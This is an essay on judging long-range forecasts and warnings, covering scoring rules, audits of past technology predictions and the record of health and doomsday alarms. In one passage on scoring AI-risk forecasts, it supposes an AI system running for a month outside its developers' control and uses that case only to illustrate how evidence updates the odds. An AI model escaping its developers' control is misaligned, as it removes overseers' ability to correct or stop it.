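The table turns some common phrases into curves, assuming that the speaker makes the prediction on 1 January. Every row except "probably next year" uses the same chance for each year until the event happens. The "probably next year" row gives 10% to the current year and 60% to the next, then a one-in-three chance for each later year if the event still hasn't happened.

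| Phrase and reading | By end of year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A 50% chance within five years" | 13% | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| "Within five years", said flatly and read as 90% | 37% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| "Probably next year" | 10% | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| "Soon", read as even odds within two years | 29% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| "Soon", read as even odds within ten years | 7% | 13% | 29% | 50% |

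Another reader could defend different numbers, especially for "soon", but some predictions fail on any sensible reading. Mueller quotes a 1982 bestseller, *The Fate of the Earth*, which said that humanity would "soon" have to choose between destroying itself and getting rid of nuclear weapons. Even on the ten-year reading, the chance of reaching 2026 without either outcome would be about 5%.

Some speakers supply two points on the curve themselves. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei as saying in February 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". "Possibly" could mean anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and "almost certainly" should mean above 90%. His score will therefore fall only a little if 2027 ends without such a system, but a great deal if 2030 does.

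### Scoring before the deadline

A reader doesn't have to wait until the last deadline. Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they call such data right-censored. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, score the forecast only on what an observer can know at the review date, which is either when the event happened or that it hasn't happened yet. If F(c) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by review date c, the logarithmic score for "not yet" is

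−ln(1 − F(c)).

If the event has happened, the score is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the forecaster's probability density at the actual date t.

Suppose that two years ago one person gave the event a 50% chance within five years, and another said it would probably happen the following year. The event has not happened. On the curves in the table, the first person gave this outcome a 76% chance and scores 0.28, and the second gave it 30% and scores 1.20. The evidence so far favours the first by 0.76 to 0.30, or about 2.5 to 1. A reader who prefers the Brier score can apply it to each deadline that has passed. The scores at the end of each of the two years add up to about 0.08 for the first person and 0.50 for the second.

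A reviewer must not use inside knowledge of the event to choose the review date, for example by publishing an audit the day before a breakthrough he has heard will be announced. Taggart and colleagues show that an early review can soundly score a forecaster's median date, the one with even odds on either side, but not her average expected date. An early score for a median still discards information. At a review in 2028, medians of 2032 and 2050 receive the same score, although the full probability curves behind them would probably score differently.

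*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models forecast, scores some unresolved questions by the squared gap between a model's forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowds tend to approach the truth as the deadline nears. This method seems sensible for an election next month but is close to useless for visionary forecasts, which are by definition far from the common view and would score badly until the crowd agreed with them.

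Sometimes we can tell that forecasters are overconfident before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Anyone could have answered "between 0 and 100%", but people gave such narrow and scattered ranges that at most half could be right, whatever the result. Professionals are overconfident too. Brier reports a series of 85 early rain forecasts in which it rained only half the time when forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more.

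### The prediction that is always five years away

Suppose a commentator says every January that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. He may be consistent even if he says this for twenty years, though critics will accuse him of moving the deadline. If the chance is the same every year, call it h, then (1 − h)⁵ = 0.5, which makes h about 13%. After a year without human-level AI, the chance for the next five years is still 50%, so he should repeat his forecast. He would be inconsistent if he kept his original deadline and still gave it 50%, because with three of the five years gone, his view implies only a 24% chance for the remaining two.

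He can be consistent and still be wrong. On his view, ten years without the event had a 25% chance and twenty years had about 6%. For a rival who had always said 10% within five years, the chances were 81% and 66%. The evidence therefore favours the rival by about 3 to 1 after ten years and 10 to 1 after twenty.

The commentator's chance of missing every time over the twenty years is 1 in 16, because there are four successive five-year periods at 50% each. A hostile auditor could exaggerate this failure by treating the sixteen annual forecasts that have expired by the end of the twentieth year as separate coin tosses, which gives a chance of 1 in 65,536. That figure is too low because the forecasts overlap, and one quiet year can count against up to five of them.

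The speaker who is nearly certain each time does much worse. If he gives a 95% chance of AI within five years, and repeats the forecast whenever the deadline passes, his forecasts imply a 1 in 400 chance of ten years without it and a 1 in 160,000 chance of twenty. He gets a Brier score of 0.90 for each missed deadline, while the commentator who said 50% gets 0.25. Newspapers may describe both men as having predicted AI "within five years" for two decades, so an auditor needs the original wording.

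Even the 50% commentator should eventually have doubts, unless he was certain of the yearly rate. If he started out thinking 13% and 2% were equally plausible, ten quiet years should cut his confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 23%. He can reasonably repeat his forecast for twenty years only if he can point to evidence that offsets the quiet years, such as AI systems improving faster than he expected.

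### What a quiet decade says about a 10% warning

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If we treat that as exactly 10% and compare him with a rival who says 1%, he gave survival to the deadline a 90% chance and the rival gave it 99%. If everyone is still alive at the deadline, the evidence favours the rival by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally credible should then favour the rival only slightly, at odds of about 52 to 48.

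Reviewing the forecast earlier would show even less. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline correctly in its body, but its summary says "this decade". If the yearly risk is constant and humanity survives to the end of 2030, his logarithmic penalty would be 0.05 under his real deadline and 0.11 under the shortened one. Both penalties are small, but the summary's error more than doubles his.

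Mueller predicts that if people are still here in ten years, the alarmists "will be free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right". They would be wrong, because 90% is the probability they gave to survival, not a measure of how accurate they were. Their Brier score would be 0.01, slightly worse than the rival's 0.0001. But Mueller couldn't claim much of a victory either, since his score would be only slightly better than theirs even if he had put the risk at zero.

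Mueller also calls today's alarmists "more cagey" than Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 thought that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. He is right, and their caution is an improvement. If we read Morgenthau as giving a 95% chance of war within twenty years, the peaceful outcome was 18 times as likely under a rival forecast of 10%. A low number gives less protection than Mueller's joke suggests, because it scores badly if the disaster happens. The person who said 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.81, while someone who had said 90% would get 0.01 (lower is better).

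Mueller is more convincing when he suggests that alarmists move on to other fashionable fears. Someone who issues many 10% warnings builds up a record that others can test. If the warnings are independent and well calibrated, the chance that none of them comes true is 0.9 raised to the number of warnings, which is about 4.7% after twenty-nine. If none has come true by then, the record favours a rival who always said 1% by about 16 to 1. But independence is a demanding condition. Twenty-nine researchers who warn of the same catastrophe in the same decade provide only one test, and one person repeating the warning each decade would need 290 years to provide twenty-nine.

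Whether a 10% chance of harm would justify costly precautions also depends on the size of the harm.

### When nobody would be left to keep score

Extinction forecasts are also hard to score fairly, because anyone left to score them must have survived, and in that case the lower probability always gets the better score. This removes the incentive to state an honest probability. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is q but states p expects a Brier penalty of (1 − q)p², because her forecast is scored only if extinction doesn't happen. She minimises that penalty by stating 0%, whatever she believes.

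One response is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters when their answers match those of another group. This gives them a reason to look for the answer that other careful people would reach. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to reciprocal scoring, a proper score or simple introspection. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than introspection, and slightly but not significantly less accurate answers than the proper score. Respondents under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper score. But the method rewards agreement, whether or not the shared answer is true, so someone who has noticed a danger that others have missed would lose points for reporting it.

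Better evidence has to come from events that people would survive. In the study that put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, the same superforecasters and experts gave a 2.1% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, according to the Irish Times. Survivors could score that forecast, but nobody wants such a test, and it might not come for decades. Smaller and earlier events are more useful, if the two sides predict different outcomes for them.

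For example, suppose a pessimist gives a 60% chance, and a sceptic 10%, that by 2030 an AI system will run for a month outside its developers' control. If it happens, the evidence favours the pessimist's forecast by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Either result is much stronger evidence than the 1.1 to 1 from a quiet decade. Both people have to write down their probabilities in advance, because otherwise each could claim afterwards to have expected the outcome.

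They also have to say what the event would imply about extinction, because a sceptic may expect AI systems to escape occasionally and still think people would always regain control. The pessimist might put the risk of extinction at 15% if the escape happens and 2.5% if it doesn't, which averages to his overall 10%. If he would say 10% either way, the escape wouldn't test his warning.

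## How past technology forecasts turned out

People can check forecasts of ordinary inventions once their dates pass, but nobody would survive to mark an extinction forecast correct. Several researchers have checked large numbers of old invention forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from under 10% to almost 90%. Much of that spread arises because they chose different forecasters and used different rules for what counts as correct. Anyone who wants a base rate from this work needs to know how the researchers arrived at each figure.

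### Two mistakes about atomic energy

People who argue about predictions usually cite a famous mistake rather than audits of past forecasts. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which a team in Chicago achieved in December 1942.

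Rutherford's original claim was narrower than most retellings suggest. He was describing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and The Times reports him as saying that on average nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way". He was right about that method, but wrong to go on to dismiss atomic power in general.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". His forecast was too optimistic, and that generation still pays for electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

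The two anecdotes are about the same technology, but one suggests that experts are too timid and the other that they promise too much. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting work this way, with optimists listing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed badly.

Neither kind of list gives a base rate, and neither did Mueller's collection of failed prophecies. Suppose a book collects forty confident denials that turned out wrong. If experts made fifty confident denials in all during that period, they were wrong 80% of the time, but if they made two thousand, they were wrong only 2% of the time. The book would be the same in both cases, because it leaves out correct denials, such as the many dismissals of perpetual motion machines.

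### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

A better method is to grade every item on a complete list of forecasts. *The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts with backgrounds in industry and academia grade the list.

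Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how each judge marked each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 plain wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Because the marks were averaged, a forecast could pass even if half the judges said it had not happened yet. For example, four marks of 1 and four of 3 average exactly 2.

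The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives came near the bottom. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright thinks the steady growth in computing capability and fall in its cost were already visible in 1967, so a forecaster could project them forward.

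Kahn and Wiener also indicated roughly how confident they were, which is unusual. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely to succeed before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser rejects a milder reading, in which they agreed only that each item had a good chance, because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. If even those could have a chance as high as 83%, the items on the main list must have had a higher one.

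That is severe overconfidence. If the pair gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average Brier score was 0.45 (lower is better). Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But their list would still have been useful to a reader who gave its items roughly even odds and trusted the computing items more.

### Auditing forecasts by the hundred

While Kahn and Wiener were only two people, analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy (later Bryce Space and Technology), collected forecasts from many sources for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) report the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first round covered 310 forecasts that the analysts could verify.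 In a second round, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify only 1,055.

The Tauri analysts counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction. A 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 succeeded if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003. Because the margin grows with the horizon, the rule is quite lenient on long-range forecasts. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The forecast was wrong, since the level in 2000 was about 370 and reached 380 around 2005. It would still count as a success under the rule, which allows a 28-year forecast a margin of more than eight years.

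Even with this allowance, only about 38 or 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, and only 14% of those with horizons of eleven years or more. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, while forecasts based on expert opinion most often came true at some point. The researchers concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

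The grantmaker Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000*, *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports. Analysts checked the outcomes of 435 of them, using at least two sources where possible, and a senior analyst reviewed their work. Under the same 30% rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate in this sample barely varied with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years, and 36% beyond that.

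This is hard to reconcile with the 14% in the earlier study. Mullins also included population and economic forecasts, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The choice of documents may explain more. Two NASA reports contributed 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If all of those were about technology, the other technology forecasts succeeded only about one time in five, not far from the earlier figure. The base rate is therefore rough, because it depends heavily on two reports from one agency.

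One of Mullins's main findings, that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, does not hold for expert opinion. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, while Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins treated the lack of such a result as evidence that the method was better. Trend analysis, computer models and scenarios did beat the guess by a clear margin.

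Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but could measure this only for events that had happened, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Many of the other 187 must have been for events that still had not happened, so leaving them out hides a good deal of undue optimism.

The figures also count against the earlier conclusion about experts. Only 19 of Mullins's 58 expert forecasts had come true, whether or not on the predicted date, a lower share than for any other method with a decent sample. But nearly all 58 came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the low share may reflect that study more than experts in general.

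### Military technology, and a kinder rule

The most encouraging audit is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of which was an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit allowed. At least four of them scored each statement.

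The average accuracy was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the statements were at least half true and 89% pointed to a promising line of research. Leaving out the seven statements that were exactly half true lowers the 81% to 73%. Kott and Perconti still describe the accuracy as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

These rates are so much higher than Fye's 14% mainly because the test was easier to pass. A technology counted as available if someone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. It did not have to be widely adopted. Kott and Perconti defend this choice by arguing that armies often wait for a war before they buy, and that a forecast of technology should not depend on politics. That is reasonable for someone planning a research budget,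 but it makes 76% a poor guide for judging claims that a technology will change how people live.

It also helped that the two men left out sources with too little technical detail and statements too vague to assess. But they also removed caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a flat prediction, which could make a careful forecaster look less accurate. Some of the remaining statements contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected no electromagnetic guns on any ground or air platform. At least one had to be wrong, and it was unlikely that both were.

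As in Albright's audit, forecasts about information technology did better. Statements about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

None of these audits counts the inventions that forecasters failed to mention. Someone who correctly predicted ten minor gadgets but missed the internet would still get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon can suffer as badly as one that prepares for the wrong weapon.

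### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Government reports and military studies tend to make more cautious claims than the people now called visionary or alarmist. For a closer comparison, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he explains that these writers predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, were probably thoughtful about it, and were not famous merely for having been right. Clarke is a doubtful case on the last point, since he is partly famous for his early proposal for communications satellites.

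Leech (2022) writes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the results for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were not great "but weren't terrible either". Excluding predictions that Arb considered ambiguous, Asimov and Clarke were each right a little under half the time. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's was poor. He added that today's forecasters of advanced AI have surveys, long technical reports and calibration training that the novelists lacked, though he acknowledged that how much these help is debatable.

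The blogger Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict later in 2022. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people he already knew to be right or wrong. He found many of their predictions too vague to score. None of the futurists he could score were more than about 10% accurate, with the physicist Michio Kaku at about 3% and Ray Kurzweil at about 7%. Some people not on the list did far better, which Luu credited to their detailed knowledge of the fields they wrote about. He also thought Arb's graders had been too generous.

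In one of his best-known predictions, Asimov wrote in 1964 that robots would "neither be common nor very good in 2014, but they will be in existence". This was sensible and restrained at a time when other people expected mechanical butlers, but it carried little risk of being wrong. A robot was already working in an American car factory in 1961, so the part about existence was true when he wrote it, and he never said what "very good" meant. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about how to score the prediction.

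### One prediction by Kurzweil, graded several ways

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 has not yet come due, but many of his earlier predictions have. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the world of 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of these predictions and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who with Kaj Sotala devised the procedure for extracting checkable claims, divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them. The volunteers rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. When Armstrong did the same with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as simply false.

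The gap between 86% and less than half comes mostly from how graders read individual sentences. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He defended this by pointing out that people carried computers in their pockets and wore music players clipped to their clothes. A lenient grader could accept that, because portable computers in 1999 were heavy and carried under an arm, and Kurzweil had foreseen that they would shrink and move onto the body.

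A strict grader would not count a phone in a pocket as a computer embedded in clothing. On that reading, the prediction required computers built into garments, watches and rings to be common in 2009, and they were not. Smartwatches became common only in the second half of the 2010s, so the prediction fails even with the Tauri Group's 30% margin, which would have extended the deadline to 2012. An Albright judge might well have marked it "not yet". But it would probably pass under Kott and Perconti's rule, which does not depend on sales, because Fossil had put a wristwatch containing a full handheld computer on the market in 2005.

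The strict reading seems right here, since "commonly" and "embedded" are the words that made the prediction bold. Kurzweil still deserves some credit for the direction, just as Kott and Perconti credit a promising line of research, but he can't count it as a full success for a prediction with a set date.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a reason to be lenient. In *2015 Technology Predictions*, Van de Casteele (2016) reports a claimed success rate of 94% for Mark Anderson, who publishes ten technology predictions each year. It is unclear whether Anderson made the claim himself. Van de Casteele counted about 60% of one year's predictions as correct.

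Easy predictions can raise a forecaster's score even when the grader is strict. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, and anyone can add a few like that to a list of daring claims. But when people call someone a visionary, they care about the bold predictions. If a forecaster makes twenty safe predictions that all come true and twenty bold ones of which two come true, his overall success rate is 55%, but his success rate on the bold ones is only 10%.

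### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead because Open Philanthropy, where he worked, had to make such forecasts. He found the existing audits hard to learn from, including the one he had commissioned from Mullins.

Much of the difficulty in judging old forecasts comes from their wording. Some are easy to check, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people by that year. Others are too vague to settle. A 1964 study predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. It also predicted that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count, or one that could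 beat people at chess.

That study predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. But the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's analysts assumed they must have misunderstood the forecast.

Even an exact forecast can be impossible to check if nobody collected the data. A 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000 was hard to check because the sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that year, and it is debatable where a city ends. A forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over had a similar problem, because one source counted from age 15 and two sources gave conflicting figures.

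Besides the missing probabilities, Muehlhauser complains that the audits have no convincing baseline. To judge whether Kahn and Wiener were perceptive, we would need to know what ordinary educated people would have predicted in 1967, or what extrapolating existing trends would have given. Nobody recorded this. He is also unconvinced by the random guesses that the Tauri Group's analysts used as a baseline. His objection seems fair, since no real forecaster would choose a year at random from the next thirty-six.

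The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or paid for even the best-known long-range studies never checked how accurate they were. The audits can't establish what makes a forecast accurate, because nobody assigned the forecasting methods at random. NASA's engineers may have done well because they extended trends, or because they were predicting the results of projects that NASA would fund. It is also unclear whether a record compiled from old reports on farming and satellites applies to a different kind of question today.

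These objections are strong against any single success rate, but weaker against comparisons within one audit, because when the same judges apply the same rule to two fields, their leniency should affect both. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better than others, even though they used different judges and rules and largely different forecasts. This is the most dependable finding in this literature, although no audit rules out the possibility that people simply made easier claims about computers.

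### Base rates by field and horizon

The table collects the rates that rest on reasonably large samples. All of them are for forecasts clear enough to check.

| Field | Horizon | Share correct | Audit and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Up to 10 years | 38–39% | Fye and colleagues: event within 30% of the horizon |
| Technology | 11 years or more | 14% | Fye and colleagues: same rule |
| Technology | 10 years or more | 37% | Mullins: same rule |
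| Population | 10 years or more | 41% | Mullins: same rule |
| Economy | 10 years or more | 19% | Mullins: same rule |
| Computers and communication | Up to 33 years | About 80% | Albright: average mark from eight judges |
| Other technology | Up to 33 years | Below about 50% | Albright: same rule |
| Military information technology | 20–30 years | 87% | Kott and Perconti: a working system exists somewhere, with partial credit |
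| Weapons, armour and vehicles | 20–30 years | 65% | Kott and Perconti: same rule |

Suppose an engineering professor writes in January 2026 that a new kind of battery will be in wide use by January 2041. With the 30% margin, the forecast counts as correct if the battery comes into wide use between mid-2036 and mid-2045. A sensible starting probability for that is between 14% and 37%.

The range is wide because the two audits disagree, so a reader has to use the details of the case to narrow it. If battery costs have fallen steadily for years and the professor has only extended that trend, the upper end fits better, because almost half of the trend-based forecasts in Mullins's audit succeeded.

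If the professor claims only that someone will have built and sold such a battery by 2041, the starting probability should be well above half, as in Kott and Perconti's audit. The date is usually the weakest part of a technology forecast. In Mullins's sample, 56% of the forecast events had happened by the time of the audit, but only 36% had happened close enough to the predicted date.

Luu's accuracy ceiling of about 10% is a better starting point than anything in the table for judging a sweeping claim by a celebrated futurist, although it rests on one person's strict grading. Forecasts about AI belong to the field with the best record, but that record comes mostly from predictions that computers would become cheaper and more widespread. Predictions of human-level AI and forecasts of harm each need a separate count.

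## How past warnings turned out

Counting warnings that came true is harder than counting correct forecasts of inventions, because people give warnings to change what happens. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) comes closest to a count, but it covers only warnings that someone had already called false. It examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had overreacted to a danger to health or the environment, and found that only four were false alarms.

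### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner describe the method and list every case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Most of the cases came from a few works by critics of regulation, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The researchers looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then reviews by national agencies, and then journal articles.

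| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had overlooked other risks from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
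| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a cancer label on saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before.

Critics who called a warning a false alarm were right in four of 88 cases, or under 5%. The list leaves out warnings that nobody disputed and false ones too obscure for a critic to mention, so it can't show what share of all warnings are true.

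The definition also excludes some obvious false alarms. Many British parents refused the MMR vaccine for fear that it causes autism, and large studies found no link, but the case is not among the four false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving out the unsettled cases and the 13 that involved other or competing risks, 28 warnings were right and four were wrong. If the 11 alarms that led to no regulation were all false too, the number of wrong warnings would rise to 15, and their share from about 13% to 35%. The 35% figure is too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

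Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers were too quick to call a risk real, because they treated regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. His objection has some force, since they required high confidence to call a warning false but only a hazard and some exposure to call the risk real. The 28 risks they called real include monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators consider generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

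A warning can be well grounded even if it turns out to be wrong. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Every new strain that officials knew of had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles suggested that another was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner doubt that this was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. The officials who feared an epidemic were not alarmist, though it might have been wiser to stockpile the vaccine until the danger became clearer, as one adviser had suggested.

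The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a base rate for warnings. He judged 31 health warnings from another researcher's 1977 list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971, and found 18 valid and 13 not, according to a review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. That makes 58% valid, though the sample is small and includes only warnings that became controversial. Some of his verdicts are also open to dispute. For example, he counted a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unsettled.

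Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were true more often than those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that got heavy press coverage were no more or less likely to be true. If that still holds, the huge audience for Jacob Coxon's posts is not evidence for or against what he said.

### Catastrophes that did not arrive

Predictions that civilization or humanity would end have a much worse record than Mazur's warnings about damage to health. Mueller quotes H.G. Wells, who wrote around the end of the Second World War that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", and the American ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Bailey, in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, adds the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity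 surviving the century. That 75% chance of extinction gives him a Brier score of 0.56, worse than if he had said 50%. The ecologist Guy McPherson, quoted by the commentator Andrew Doyle, predicted without qualification that "there will be no humans on Earth by 2026".

A few of these predictions were better than the lists suggest. The British prime minister in Mueller's essay is Stanley Baldwin, who told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attacks. The war began seven years later and killed tens of millions of people. Baldwin was right to expect war and terrible bombing, but wrong about the end of civilization.

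In 1946, Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists warned that if war broke out, nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* counts this as a failed prediction because civilization was not destroyed. But the great powers have not fought such a war since, so the prediction is untested.

Critics can also treat a warning as false because the most extreme version of it failed. Palladium lists global warming among predicted apocalypses, while Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. Both can be right, since a warmer climate can do great harm without ending civilization.

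The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. His warning explains little of the difference, because farmers in Asia were already planting new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice when the book came out.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth of each of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The terms made the winner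 clear, unlike those of Martin Rees's bet with Steven Pinker on a pandemic.

Simon was lucky with the date, however, because metal prices were high in 1980. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won in more than 60% of them. So the bet is weak evidence even about metals, and almost no evidence about famine, since people can go hungry even when metal prices are low.

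Some failed forecasts came from scientists who could explain in detail how the harm would happen. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and Richard Turco helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, they warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise into the stratosphere and ruin harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned for months. Near the fires, it was dark at noon and temperatures fell by several degrees. But Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew research aircraft through the smoke and found almost all of it below six kilometres, too low to spread around the world or stay up for long. The harvests did not fail, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

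Sagan and Turco were right that enough smoke in the stratosphere would cool the ground, but wrong about how high the smoke from burning oil wells would rise. When a forecast depends on several steps, one mistaken step can make it fail. Their error does not refute the theory of nuclear winter, because a burning city might send smoke higher than an oil well.

### Warnings that people ignored

The chapter by Hansen and Tickner is part of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency series mostly about dangers that governments acted on too late. The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

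Asbestos is one of the worst cases of delay in acting on a warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and described its sharp, jagged particles. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the 2010s about 2,500 people a year in Britain were still dying of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

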